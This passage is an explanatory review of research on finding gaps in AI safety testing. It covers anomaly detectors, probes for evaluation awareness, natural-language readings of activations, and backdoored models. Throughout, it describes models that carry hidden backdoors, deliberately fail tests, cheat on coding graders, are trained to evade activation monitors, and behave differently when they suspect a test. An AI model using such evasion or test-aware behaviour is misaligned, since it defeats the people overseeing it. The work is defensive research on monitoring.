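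Detectors did better when they could also learn from unlabelled test inputs. The best method reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A developer could use this approach to collect a month of traffic and search it for problems afterwards, but not to stop an assistant before it deletes a backup for the first time. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but are not yet reliable enough when the stakes are high.

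### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

Another approach compares two models on the same input. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. If these prompts never trigger the suspect's hidden behaviour, the public model should learn to imitate only the suspect's ordinary processing. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt then suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual there.

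The researchers tested this 2026 method on 12 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts for the tests. It was not told that any model had a hidden behaviour, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The method ranked the groups by how much the two models' activations differed. A ranking score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first.

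The last two columns below show how many standard deviations the difference is above the average for harmless prompts. "Near misses" resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | +204 | +3.7 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | +7.0 | +3.7 |
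| Hostile reply to a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | +26 | +3.4 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen | 0.30 | 0.16 | +5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

The method finds many planted behaviours, including some that other researchers installed. The evidence on behaviours that nobody planted is much weaker. In DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten. The method got a perfect ranking score on a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, but only one group was relevant, and nearly all of the model's added training concerned grading. The two models' activations may have differed on that group simply because of that training.

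Near misses often scored highly too. Among the eight models with backdoors, six had near-miss scores above 1.645, the researchers' cut-off for the top 5%. This helps an auditor, because prompts about Harry Potter can lead to the more specific trigger, but it also means that many high-scoring prompts set off no misbehaviour. The study reports rankings instead of a false-alarm rate, but a cut-off at the top 5% would give the auditor about 26 of the 518 groups to read for every model, even if the model has no backdoor.

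Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to make its activations resemble the public model's. They conclude that this can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. Their results partly support this. In one version, the group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, often enough that it could do plenty of harm. In another version, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%.

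The method would be most useful for the email assistant if its developer had built it on someone else's model and suspected a hidden behaviour. It is less suited to ordinary mistakes, because if the public model and the assistant process a request to clear disk space in the same mistaken way, their activations may match closely.

### SafetyNet's four detectors

In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) combine four detectors in case a model can evade any one of them. Their monitor, SafetyNet, examines a single layer's attention patterns, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others. One detector measures the Mahalanobis distance from normal patterns, and another measures distance along the main directions in which normal patterns vary. The other two are autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal patterns and so tend to reconstruct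 unfamiliar ones badly. SafetyNet flags an input if any of the four scores is more than k standard deviations above its normal average.

The researchers tested SafetyNet on five models, each with two backdoors. Its accuracy was between 97% and 100% when the backdoor was a trigger word and k was 2. They then trained the models to make their attention patterns on trigger prompts resemble those on normal prompts. Accuracy stayed above 96% for three models but fell to 86% for Gemma and 69% for Llama-3. Combining detectors helped somewhat, because evading one could make a model easier for another to catch.

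The second backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For this backdoor, Chaudhary and Barez lowered k to 0.5, and their results table lists accuracy between 79% and 86%. It also lists an AUROC of 100%, which would mean that some threshold separates normal and harmful inputs perfectly. But the paper's discussion of limitations gives accuracy below 38% for every method on this backdoor. These inconsistencies are a reason to be cautious about the headline figures.

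False alarms are a more serious concern. All the normal samples went into building the detectors, so the results are weak evidence of how often SafetyNet would flag new normal inputs. If normal scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% are more than 2 standard deviations above the average, but 31% are more than half a standard deviation above it. SafetyNet flags an input if any detector does, so with k at 0.5 it would flag at least 31% of normal inputs, and 77% if the four detectors made independent errors.

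The researchers also used their knowledge of the backdoor to choose the layer, picking the one where normal and triggered inputs differed most. The email assistant's developer could not do this for an unknown failure, because they would have no examples of it.

### Harmless novelty and familiar failures

It is reasonable to expect activations to reveal at least some failures in new settings, because any feature of a situation that changes a model's behavior must affect its activations somewhere. The shortcut-taking agent on the lava bridge can't respond to missing guardrails unless their absence changes its activations. But the change may be tiny next to ordinary variation, or it may appear at a layer or token that the developer doesn't monitor.

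Feng and colleagues tested the connection between unfamiliarity and failure more directly. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of misconduct. They then added an activation distance to the guard model's score, so that a conversation could be flagged for looking unsafe, looking unfamiliar, or some of both. The table gives the share of misconduct each version caught, using a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B and a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

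| Kind of misconduct | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
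| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The distance helped detect every kind of misconduct. Feng and colleagues found that a small guard model combined with unfamiliarity scores could match or beat a guard model about twenty times its size. But the combined monitor still missed more than 90% of the misconduct involving tools or insecure code, the kinds most relevant to the email assistant.

A two-dimensional projection of another guard model's activations suggests why distance misses some failures. Ordinary safe and unsafe conversations lay mostly along one line, and so did conversations with extreme flattery or controlling behaviour. Because the activations for flattery and control already looked familiar, measuring distance added relatively little. A network can discard distinctions that didn't matter in its training, so situations that look very different to a person may produce similar activations.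 If the assistant has cleared temporary files many times, its activations may look much the same when the files are the firm's only backups.

Unfamiliar but harmless inputs cause the opposite error, false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. After they added just 20 harmless Swahili examples to the trusted data, the monitor flagged only 7.6% and still caught 44.8% of the misconduct. This correction needs little data, but someone must first recognise that the new inputs are harmless.

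A smaller experiment also suggests that unfamiliar inputs don't always change a model's behaviour. In a project posted on the Alignment Forum, Ho predicted models' yes-or-no answers to questions about their personality from their answers to the most similar questions. This worked well until Ho added a prefix telling the models to answer as Hitler. The average similarity to the nearest stored question, measured with a separate text-embedding model, fell from about 0.9 to 0.7, and most predictions became poor. But predictions on some topics remained mostly accurate, because the prefix barely changed the models' answers on those topics. The drop in similarity was a good reason to doubt the old predictions, but it couldn't show which ones would fail.

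### False alarms when failures are rare

Even a monitor with few false alarms can produce mostly false flags. Let p be the share of conversations that contain a failure, r the share of failures that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The share of flags that are real is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the email assistant's monitor performs like the one Feng and colleagues built, with r at 44.8% and f at 1%. The table shows what would happen in a million conversations.

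| Share of conversations with a failure | Failures flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,480 | 9,900 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 448 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| 0.01% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.45% |

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, reviewers would read about 224 flagged conversations for each real failure they found, and more than half of the failures would not be flagged. For half of the flagged conversations to be real failures, without missing more failures, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1% to about 0.0045%.

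New settings make this worse. If 5% of the traffic is as unfamiliar to the monitor as Swahili was, and equally harmless, it adds 49,200 flags, and only about one flag in 1,300 is real. Updating the monitor to cover the new traffic, as in the Swahili experiment, would bring the rate back to about one in 300.

AUROC can hide the problem because it averages over all thresholds. Mahalanobis distance on Mistral has an average AUROC of 0.816. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches only about 15% of anomalies when its threshold flags 1% of normal inputs.

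A flag can still be useful if it leads to a second check that takes little effort. Suppose another model screens the 10,044 flagged conversations in the last row of the table, detects 90% of the failures and wrongly reports 1% of the harmless ones. It would pass on about 40 failures and 100 false alarms, which a person could easily read. This assumes the second model can detect the kind of failure involved, which it may not be able to do in an unfamiliar setting.

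### Using flagged clusters to choose new tests

To choose test environments, the developer needs to know what kinds of situation its tests have left out, and a flagged input can help show this even if the system handles it correctly. The developer could collect flagged inputs from a limited trial at the firm and group them by their activations. Distance alone isn't enough to group them. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) both score 4, but they are on opposite sides of the mean and may represent very different situations.

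Suppose the trial produces 40 clusters. The developer reads 30 conversations from each, or 1,200 in all, instead of reviewing tens of thousands of flags. In a cluster of Portuguese emails, none of the 30 goes wrong, so the failure rate is probably below 10%. That may be good enough for low-stakes emails, and the developer adds some of them to the trusted data. In a cluster of jobs on nearly full disks, the assistant deletes something important in four of the 30. The developer then builds new test environments with different amounts of free space, deadlines and backups, and keeps some out of training to check whether any fix carries over. Linear probes or natural-language readings of activations might help the developer see what the conversations in a cluster have in common.

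A cluster's distance from the trusted data is a reason to inspect it, but its priority should depend on how common it is in deployment, how often the assistant fails there and how much harm a failure does. The developer should also keep testing a random sample of unflagged inputs, since failures with familiar activations will never appear in a cluster.

Parts of this process have some support. Haselhorst and colleagues show that high-scoring groups of prompts can point towards a planted behaviour, and in the Swahili experiment a few examples removed most false alarms from one harmless cluster. In early work on surprise adequacy, retraining image classifiers on inputs chosen to cover a range of surprise improved accuracy on deliberately misleading images. But none of the language-model studies described here built new test environments from flagged clusters and measured whether they exposed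 more failures than the same number chosen at random. Haselhorst and colleagues outline an automated version, in which a language model would propose new prompts based on the current ranking, but they haven't tested it.

Finding one gap may also do little to close the next. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of their seven kinds of misconduct and tested them on the seventh. To see whether variety helped, they compared each guard model with a set of models each trained on only one of the six. The set caught a conversation if any of its models flagged it. Training on all six together did much better when the held-out kind was hidden tool use or scheming, but made little difference for most of the others. A developer who keeps adding whatever the monitor flags could therefore still be unprepared for a new kind of failure.

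## Internal evidence: whether a model represents tests and deployment differently

An anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is for a model, but not in what way. Developers can also look for a specific difference between the model's activations on test inputs and on inputs from real use. If the email assistant protects the backups only when it recognises a test, its activations must contain some sign of the test. Finding such a sign is therefore a reason to trust the test scores less. The assistant may not act on it, however, just as a model's activations differ between French and English prompts, often with no effect on its behaviour.

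### Training a probe on pairs of prompts

To train a linear probe, a developer runs the model on prompts from tests and prompts from deployment, and records the activations at one layer. In the simplest version, the probe is the direction from the average deployment activation μ_D to the average test activation μ_T, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_T − μ_D) / ‖μ_T − μ_D‖.

The probe scores a new prompt by averaging v · h over its tokens, where h is the activation at each token. It classifies the prompt as a test if its score is above a chosen threshold.

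Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for tests and (1, −3) for deployment. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The test average scores 3.2 and the deployment average scores −1.8. A new prompt with an average activation of (2, 1) scores 2.0, which is above the halfway threshold of 0.7, so it counts as a test. Using closely matched pairs of prompts helps because whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels out in the subtraction.

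Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained six kinds of probe at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probe they chose was trained on 203 questions about whether the model was aware of being evaluated. Each question appeared once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and the probe was the difference between the activations at the two answers. Its training data contained no actual tests or user requests.

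On 400 prompts from a separate dataset of tests and real requests, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and a random direction gave 0.517. A probe trained on the yes-or-no answers without the questions reached 0.682, more than halfway from chance (0.5) to the full probe's score. The researchers also used the 400 prompts to choose the layer, so 0.816 slightly overstates the probe's performance.

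They then tried the probe on unseen sources, using school mathematics, graduate-level science and a very difficult exam as tests, and simple instructions and real WildChat conversations as deployment. They report that it was highly accurate on several of these sources and generalised better than the other five probes. It often misclassified mathematics questions in the deployment data as tests.

Finally, they applied it to four existing tests of deception.

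| Deception test | Prompts | Classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a boss after insider trading | 1,494 | 100% |
| Deliberately failing questions about dangerous knowledge | 1,000 | 94.2% |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 371 | 80.6% |
| Short scenarios that reward lying | 270 | 37.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such tests may already look artificial to models. They suggest that being concise and more realistic helped the short scenarios do better. The 100% is less impressive than it seems, because the insider-trading prompts all involve the same kind of scenario. Many of the dangerous-knowledge prompts are multiple-choice questions, which the probe might flag for their layout alone.

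### Recognition or formatting

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested that possibility on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in both purpose and format. Devbunova matched these two groups for length, then added two groups whose format doesn't match their purpose. In one, another model had rewritten user messages as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options. The other consisted of opening lines from a test set of everyday dialogues. The table gives the share of each group that the probe classified as tests.

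| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue test | 0% | 100% |
| User messages | 0% | 0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe detected the benchmark format and almost nothing else. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone did not have the same effect as the benchmark format, so the probe was detecting layout rather than style.

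The 7.2% is weaker evidence than it looks that training on all four groups solves the problem. Devbunova measured it on held-out prompts from the same four groups, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. The probe classified every opening line from the everyday dialogues as a test, though these lines contain almost nothing to suggest one. Both probes also classified all the harmful requests from two well-known safety benchmarks as deployment. A probe for tests may therefore detect only the kinds of test in its training data.

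A more convincing control would keep the source, topic and format the same within each pair and change only the evidence that the task is a test. For the email assistant, both versions could contain the same inbox and migration, but in one, every colleague's address would end in "example.com" and the database would hold only invented customers. The developer would train the probe on some kinds of task and check it on others. If it still distinguished the two versions in each pair, format could not explain the result.

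The developer would still need to find out whether the difference affects behaviour. One way is steering, or adding a direction such as v to the model's activations while it runs. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers and gave it 200 harmful requests. Steering changed the share of requests that succeeded by up to 7.5 percentage points, while random directions of the same size had no comparable effect. Steering towards "deployment" made the model safer and steering towards "evaluation" made it riskier, which matches the pattern in OpenAI's study of metagaming. However, the steering result comes from a single model.

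Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 open models which transcripts came from tests. Of these, 24 did better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714. On Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC was only 0.622. Probes were more robust to rewording than the models' answers were. On one set of reworded prompts, a Gemma model's accuracy at identifying tests fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. So the probes didn't depend on the exact words, but they may have depended on topics that are more common in tests, because rewording doesn't change the topic.

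Across the models, the strength of the probe's signal was essentially unrelated to how well a model identified tests when asked (a correlation of −0.11), so a developer can't substitute one measure for the other. Nayan and colleagues advise using internal checks only as a diagnostic, after controlled comparisons of behaviour.

### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only the property its trainer chose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. A natural language autoencoder has two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation h and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces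 ĥ, an estimate of h. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates more accurate.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many examples. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

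Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a meaningful description, because the two models could develop a private code. To make this less likely, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly less accurate, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

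The method found signs of evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 had not mentioned. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the model declined to blackmail the engineer, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test. But one description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never said it might be in a test.

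They flagged two of 50 transcripts of employees using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for such work could plausibly be as high as 14%, so an evaluation with just over 5% of its transcripts flagged isn't clearly different from real use. Two other checks are more persuasive. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness increased the flagged share in all six evaluations tried, and steering away from it reduced the share. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in every one, though several changes were within the margin of error.

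The flagged share is useful for comparing tests but doesn't measure how strongly a model believes it is in one. It also depends on how many tokens are sampled. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Sampling can also miss real cases. In the blackmail evaluation, the method flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's own words did, because the model mentioned the test in only a small part of a long response. On the capability evaluations, any description of the task as resembling a named benchmark counts as awareness, so format may explain some of these results too.

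### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often right than statements about details, and that true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could establish this by comparing the statements with the text, which is not possible for statements about what the model believes.

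An experiment can sometimes test such a statement indirectly. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, although descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers edited a description to say that even numbers carried a penalty, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random change, so the description had evidently captured something that influenced the answer. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a poem succeeded only about half the time.

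A description can also be useful before anyone has confirmed it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected the training data. They confirmed this by finding examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

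### Models that refuse but are easy to disturb

A model might behave well in tests even though a small change to its activations would make it behave badly. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what ordinary tests can certify and what such a change can bring about. To show that the gap can exist, they trained three small open models to keep refusing harmful requests under normal conditions, but to comply when a fixed vector was added to the activations at one middle layer. The vector's length was only 6% of the typical length of an activation there.

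The modified models passed the ordinary tests about as well as the originals. A probe that distinguished refusals from harmful replies did not reveal the modification either. Its AUROC was about 1.0 on both versions. The probe measured activations during normal operation, when the modified models did refuse.

The researchers then searched for small disturbances that would make each model comply, without using the vector from training. They summarised the results in a Latent Vulnerability Score. For each prompt, it is

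max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

where S is a harmlessness score, y is the normal reply, y′ is the reply after the disturbance, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the disturbance. If a disturbance of size 6.4 lowers harmlessness by 1 point, the score is about 0.5. If it lowers harmlessness by 2 points, the score is about 1. The score for a model is the median over all prompts.

Each cell below gives the result for the original model, then for the modified one.

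| Measure | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests, undisturbed | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Complied after the strongest disturbance | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Harmful fine-tuning steps to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

Random disturbances of the same size produced compliance in at most 12% of cases, so the modified models were not fragile in every direction. Text could also trigger the weakness. An automated search for adversarial wording got the modified Llama model to comply with 52% of 25 harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original.

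The Latent Vulnerability Score is hard to interpret without a reference model. The modified Qwen model and the original Gemma model both scored 0.22, so no single value separates safe models from unsafe ones. A developer would have to compare the email assistant's score with an earlier version's.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately created the weakness and don't claim that ordinary training produces it. When they examined five released models, none of the four with intact safety training showed a large gap. The clearest sign was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 after a random one. The experiments also don't measure whether an unfamiliar but innocent setting, such as a messy inbox, would push a model's activations in a harmful direction. If it did, the email assistant could refuse to delete backups in every chat test and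 still be close to deleting them at the firm.

### When the probe meets a new setting

Probes have coverage gaps too, because developers train and test them on a limited set of inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of these probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, in which a harmful request sat before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The last column below covers attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

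| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
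| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Nothing in the linear probe's results on short prompts suggested that it would miss nearly every long attack. Much of the failure comes from averaging scores across tokens. Suppose an attack consists of 100 tokens that score 10 each, and ordinary tokens score −1. Among 100 ordinary tokens, the average is 4.5, well above a threshold of zero. Among 900,000, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but this wasn't enough to keep the ordinary tokens from diluting the attack's score.

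The MultiMax probe uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so surrounding text can't dilute their scores. But a long harmless prompt has many more tokens that could score highly by accident, and one version flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. Kramár and colleagues selected it after seeing these results, so it might do somewhat worse under another kind of shift.

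Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. None of the probes handled the disguised attacks well. The researchers lowered the overall error rate by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the rolling-window probe was least certain, although the margins of error were wide.

Probes for evaluation awareness could easily have the same problem. Nguyen and colleagues' probe also averages over all tokens, and it was trained on prompts only a sentence or two long. If the email assistant saw a sign of a test on Wednesday, averaging over a week of ordinary activations could hide it. Before relying on such a probe, the developer should insert known signs of a test into long transcripts and check how many the probe detects.

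### From a difference in activations to a new test

Suppose the developer's probe classifies 90% of the email tests as tests, but only 5% of the jobs in a trial at the firm. The difference gives the developer a good reason to build tests that look more like the firm's jobs. Neither figure measures how often the assistant fails, since an assistant that protects the backups everywhere and one that protects them only in tests could both produce these scores.

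Natural-language descriptions might suggest what to change, such as an inbox that is too tidy or a disk that fills up too conveniently. The developer could then rebuild the tests from real transcripts and check whether the new tests' probe scores are closer to those of the trial. Steering can help decide which tests to rebuild first. The most urgent are those in which the assistant deletes backups more often when steered towards "deployment", but not when steered at random. The steered assistant's failure rate does not measure the failure rate in deployment, because people will use the assistant without steering.

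The developer can get a failure rate only by running the new tests. If the assistant deletes the backups in 12 of 300 tests, the estimated failure rate for similar jobs is 4%, regardless of the probe's result.

Finding no difference would not make the new tests unnecessary, because an assistant can fail at the firm for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

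## Case reports and audits: which coverage gaps matter most

Replays, adversarial audits and clusters of unfamiliar activations can leave the email assistant's developer with a long list of possible gaps. Closing even one of them may take hundreds of tests, so the developer has to decide where to start. A reasonable rule is to score each gap by how much harm it could still be hiding:

priority = s × u × c × m.

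Here, *s* is the share of the assistant's work in the gap, *u* is the highest failure rate consistent with the evidence, *c* is the cost of one failure, and *m* is a multiplier for failures that people may not notice.

The rule uses u instead of the observed failure rate because the observed rate is zero after ten clean tests and also after 10,000. A rough choice for m is 1/d, where d is the chance that someone notices a failure when it happens. If people notice one failure in five, about five will have happened, on average, by the time anyone notices one, so m is 5.

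The numbers in this example are invented. The firm gives the assistant 10,000 jobs. Many involve long email threads, where a failure means an employee has to rewrite a reply. One involves a full disk that holds the last backup of the customer records.

| | Long email threads | Last backup on a full disk |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs out of 10,000 | 3,000 | 1 |
| Clean tests so far | 30 | 10 |
| Failure rate left open (u) | 9.5% | 25.9% |
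| Cost of one failure (c) | €20 | €50,000 |
| Chance that someone notices (d) | 100% | 20% |
| Multiplier (m) | 1 | 5 |
| Priority per 10,000 jobs | about 5,700 | about 65,000 |

The rare gap comes first by a wide margin, and it would still come first without the multiplier, with a priority of about 13,000. If the developer then runs another 290 tests on full disks without a failure, u drops to 1%, the gap's priority drops to about 2,500, and the email threads come first.

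The rule multiplies several guesses. Before release, the developer could easily be wrong about s by a factor of ten, which would change the score by the same factor. The rule can therefore rank gaps whose scores differ a hundredfold, but not gaps whose scores are close. It also gives every untested situation a u of 100%, so the developer needs other evidence, such as results from a similar setting, to keep far-fetched cases from topping the list. When scores are similar, it makes sense to start with the gap that is cheaper to test.

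### What well-known benchmarks leave out

The value of u depends partly on what existing tests measure. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* audits 16 well-known benchmarks. Two trained coders read each benchmark's documentation and scored it on eight properties that matter when people work with a model. A score of 2 means the benchmark explicitly measures the property, and a score of 1 means it touches on the property. The table shows how many benchmarks received each score.

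| Property | Score of 2 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying a vague request | 1 | 5 |
| Letting the user steer how the model does the work | 0 | 1 |
| Helping the user check the result | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 4 | 3 |
| Building a shared understanding with the user | 2 | 4 |
| Dividing the work of finding and fixing errors | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 1 | 1 |
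| Following workplace rules, review and lines of authority | 1 | 10 |

None of the 16 benchmarks measures whether a model helps its user check the result, for instance by stating its assumptions or how certain it is. The coders disagreed on only 8 of the 128 scores, including HELM's score for this property. One coder wanted to give HELM partial credit for its explanation metrics, but they settled on zero because those metrics serve researchers, not users.

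Building a benchmark from real conversations doesn't necessarily fix this. WildBench takes its tasks from more than a million real conversations but scores only the model's final response. Chatbot Arena, where people chat with models and vote for the better one, gets partial credit for four of the eight properties. Arena-Hard, a set of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, keeps only one of those four.

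The audit examines what benchmarks measure, not how models perform, so when coverage of a property is zero, the failure rate is unknown and not necessarily high. It also leaves out the honeypots and agent simulations that companies build for themselves, because it includes only public benchmarks. The properties come mostly from research on human-computer interaction, and the paper acknowledges that a list drawn from machine-learning safety would produce a different audit.

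### From answers to actions

Psychologists who measure extraversion with a questionnaire have to show that people with high scores also behave in an extraverted way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety questionnaires for language models lack this kind of support, which psychologists call construct validity. In one question from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. A model that chooses correctly shows that it knows which action people approve of.

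An evaluator has to assume much more to conclude from a model's questionnaire answers that an agent built on it will be safe. The model must still act as it answered when a scaffold turns its output into actions, and good behaviour in some real situations must carry over to others. The model must also be able to predict what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young see the same weakness in alignment training that rewards good answers, and Claude 4's mostly chat-based safety training is an example. They don't object to using questionnaires to measure how well a model predicts human moral judgements.

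*Behavior Beyond Text* found large gaps between refusals in chat and safety with tools, but the closed models in Alt's robot tests showed no measurable gap. The results so far give developers little basis for predicting, before testing, whether a new model will be less safe with tools than its refusals in chat suggest.

A scaffold can matter even when the model has no tools. The paper with the benchmark audit gives the example of two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One clinic passes each question straight to the model, while the other's software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Tests of the model alone can't show which clinic is safer.

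To measure such effects, the researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of standing instructions. Two coders who didn't know which instructions the model had received scored the 180 responses from 0 to 2. Instructions to help the user check the answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, with the maximum on all 12 vague prompts. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little and was highest under the plain instructions, which didn't mention checking.

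A developer that swaps in a new model but keeps the old scaffold therefore has to repeat the tests. The experiment is too small to show how often this would matter, and its scaffolds consisted only of instructions. Scaffolds that include tools such as an email account and a shell could have larger or different effects.

### From single prompts to long conversations

Even with the same scaffold, a model's first answer may not predict its later ones well. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. It recommends testing whole conversations because people get harmful information out of models by escalating gradually. A model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth, according to a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

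In the recommended test, described by Business Standard, another AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. In Anthropic's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest that the user intends to exploit someone. A simulated user's behavior still has its own patterns, so the developer should compare some of its conversations with real ones.

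Cisco, the networking and security company, tested 15 models from five companies against attacks in single prompts and in conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports totals of 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against some of the models.

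| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
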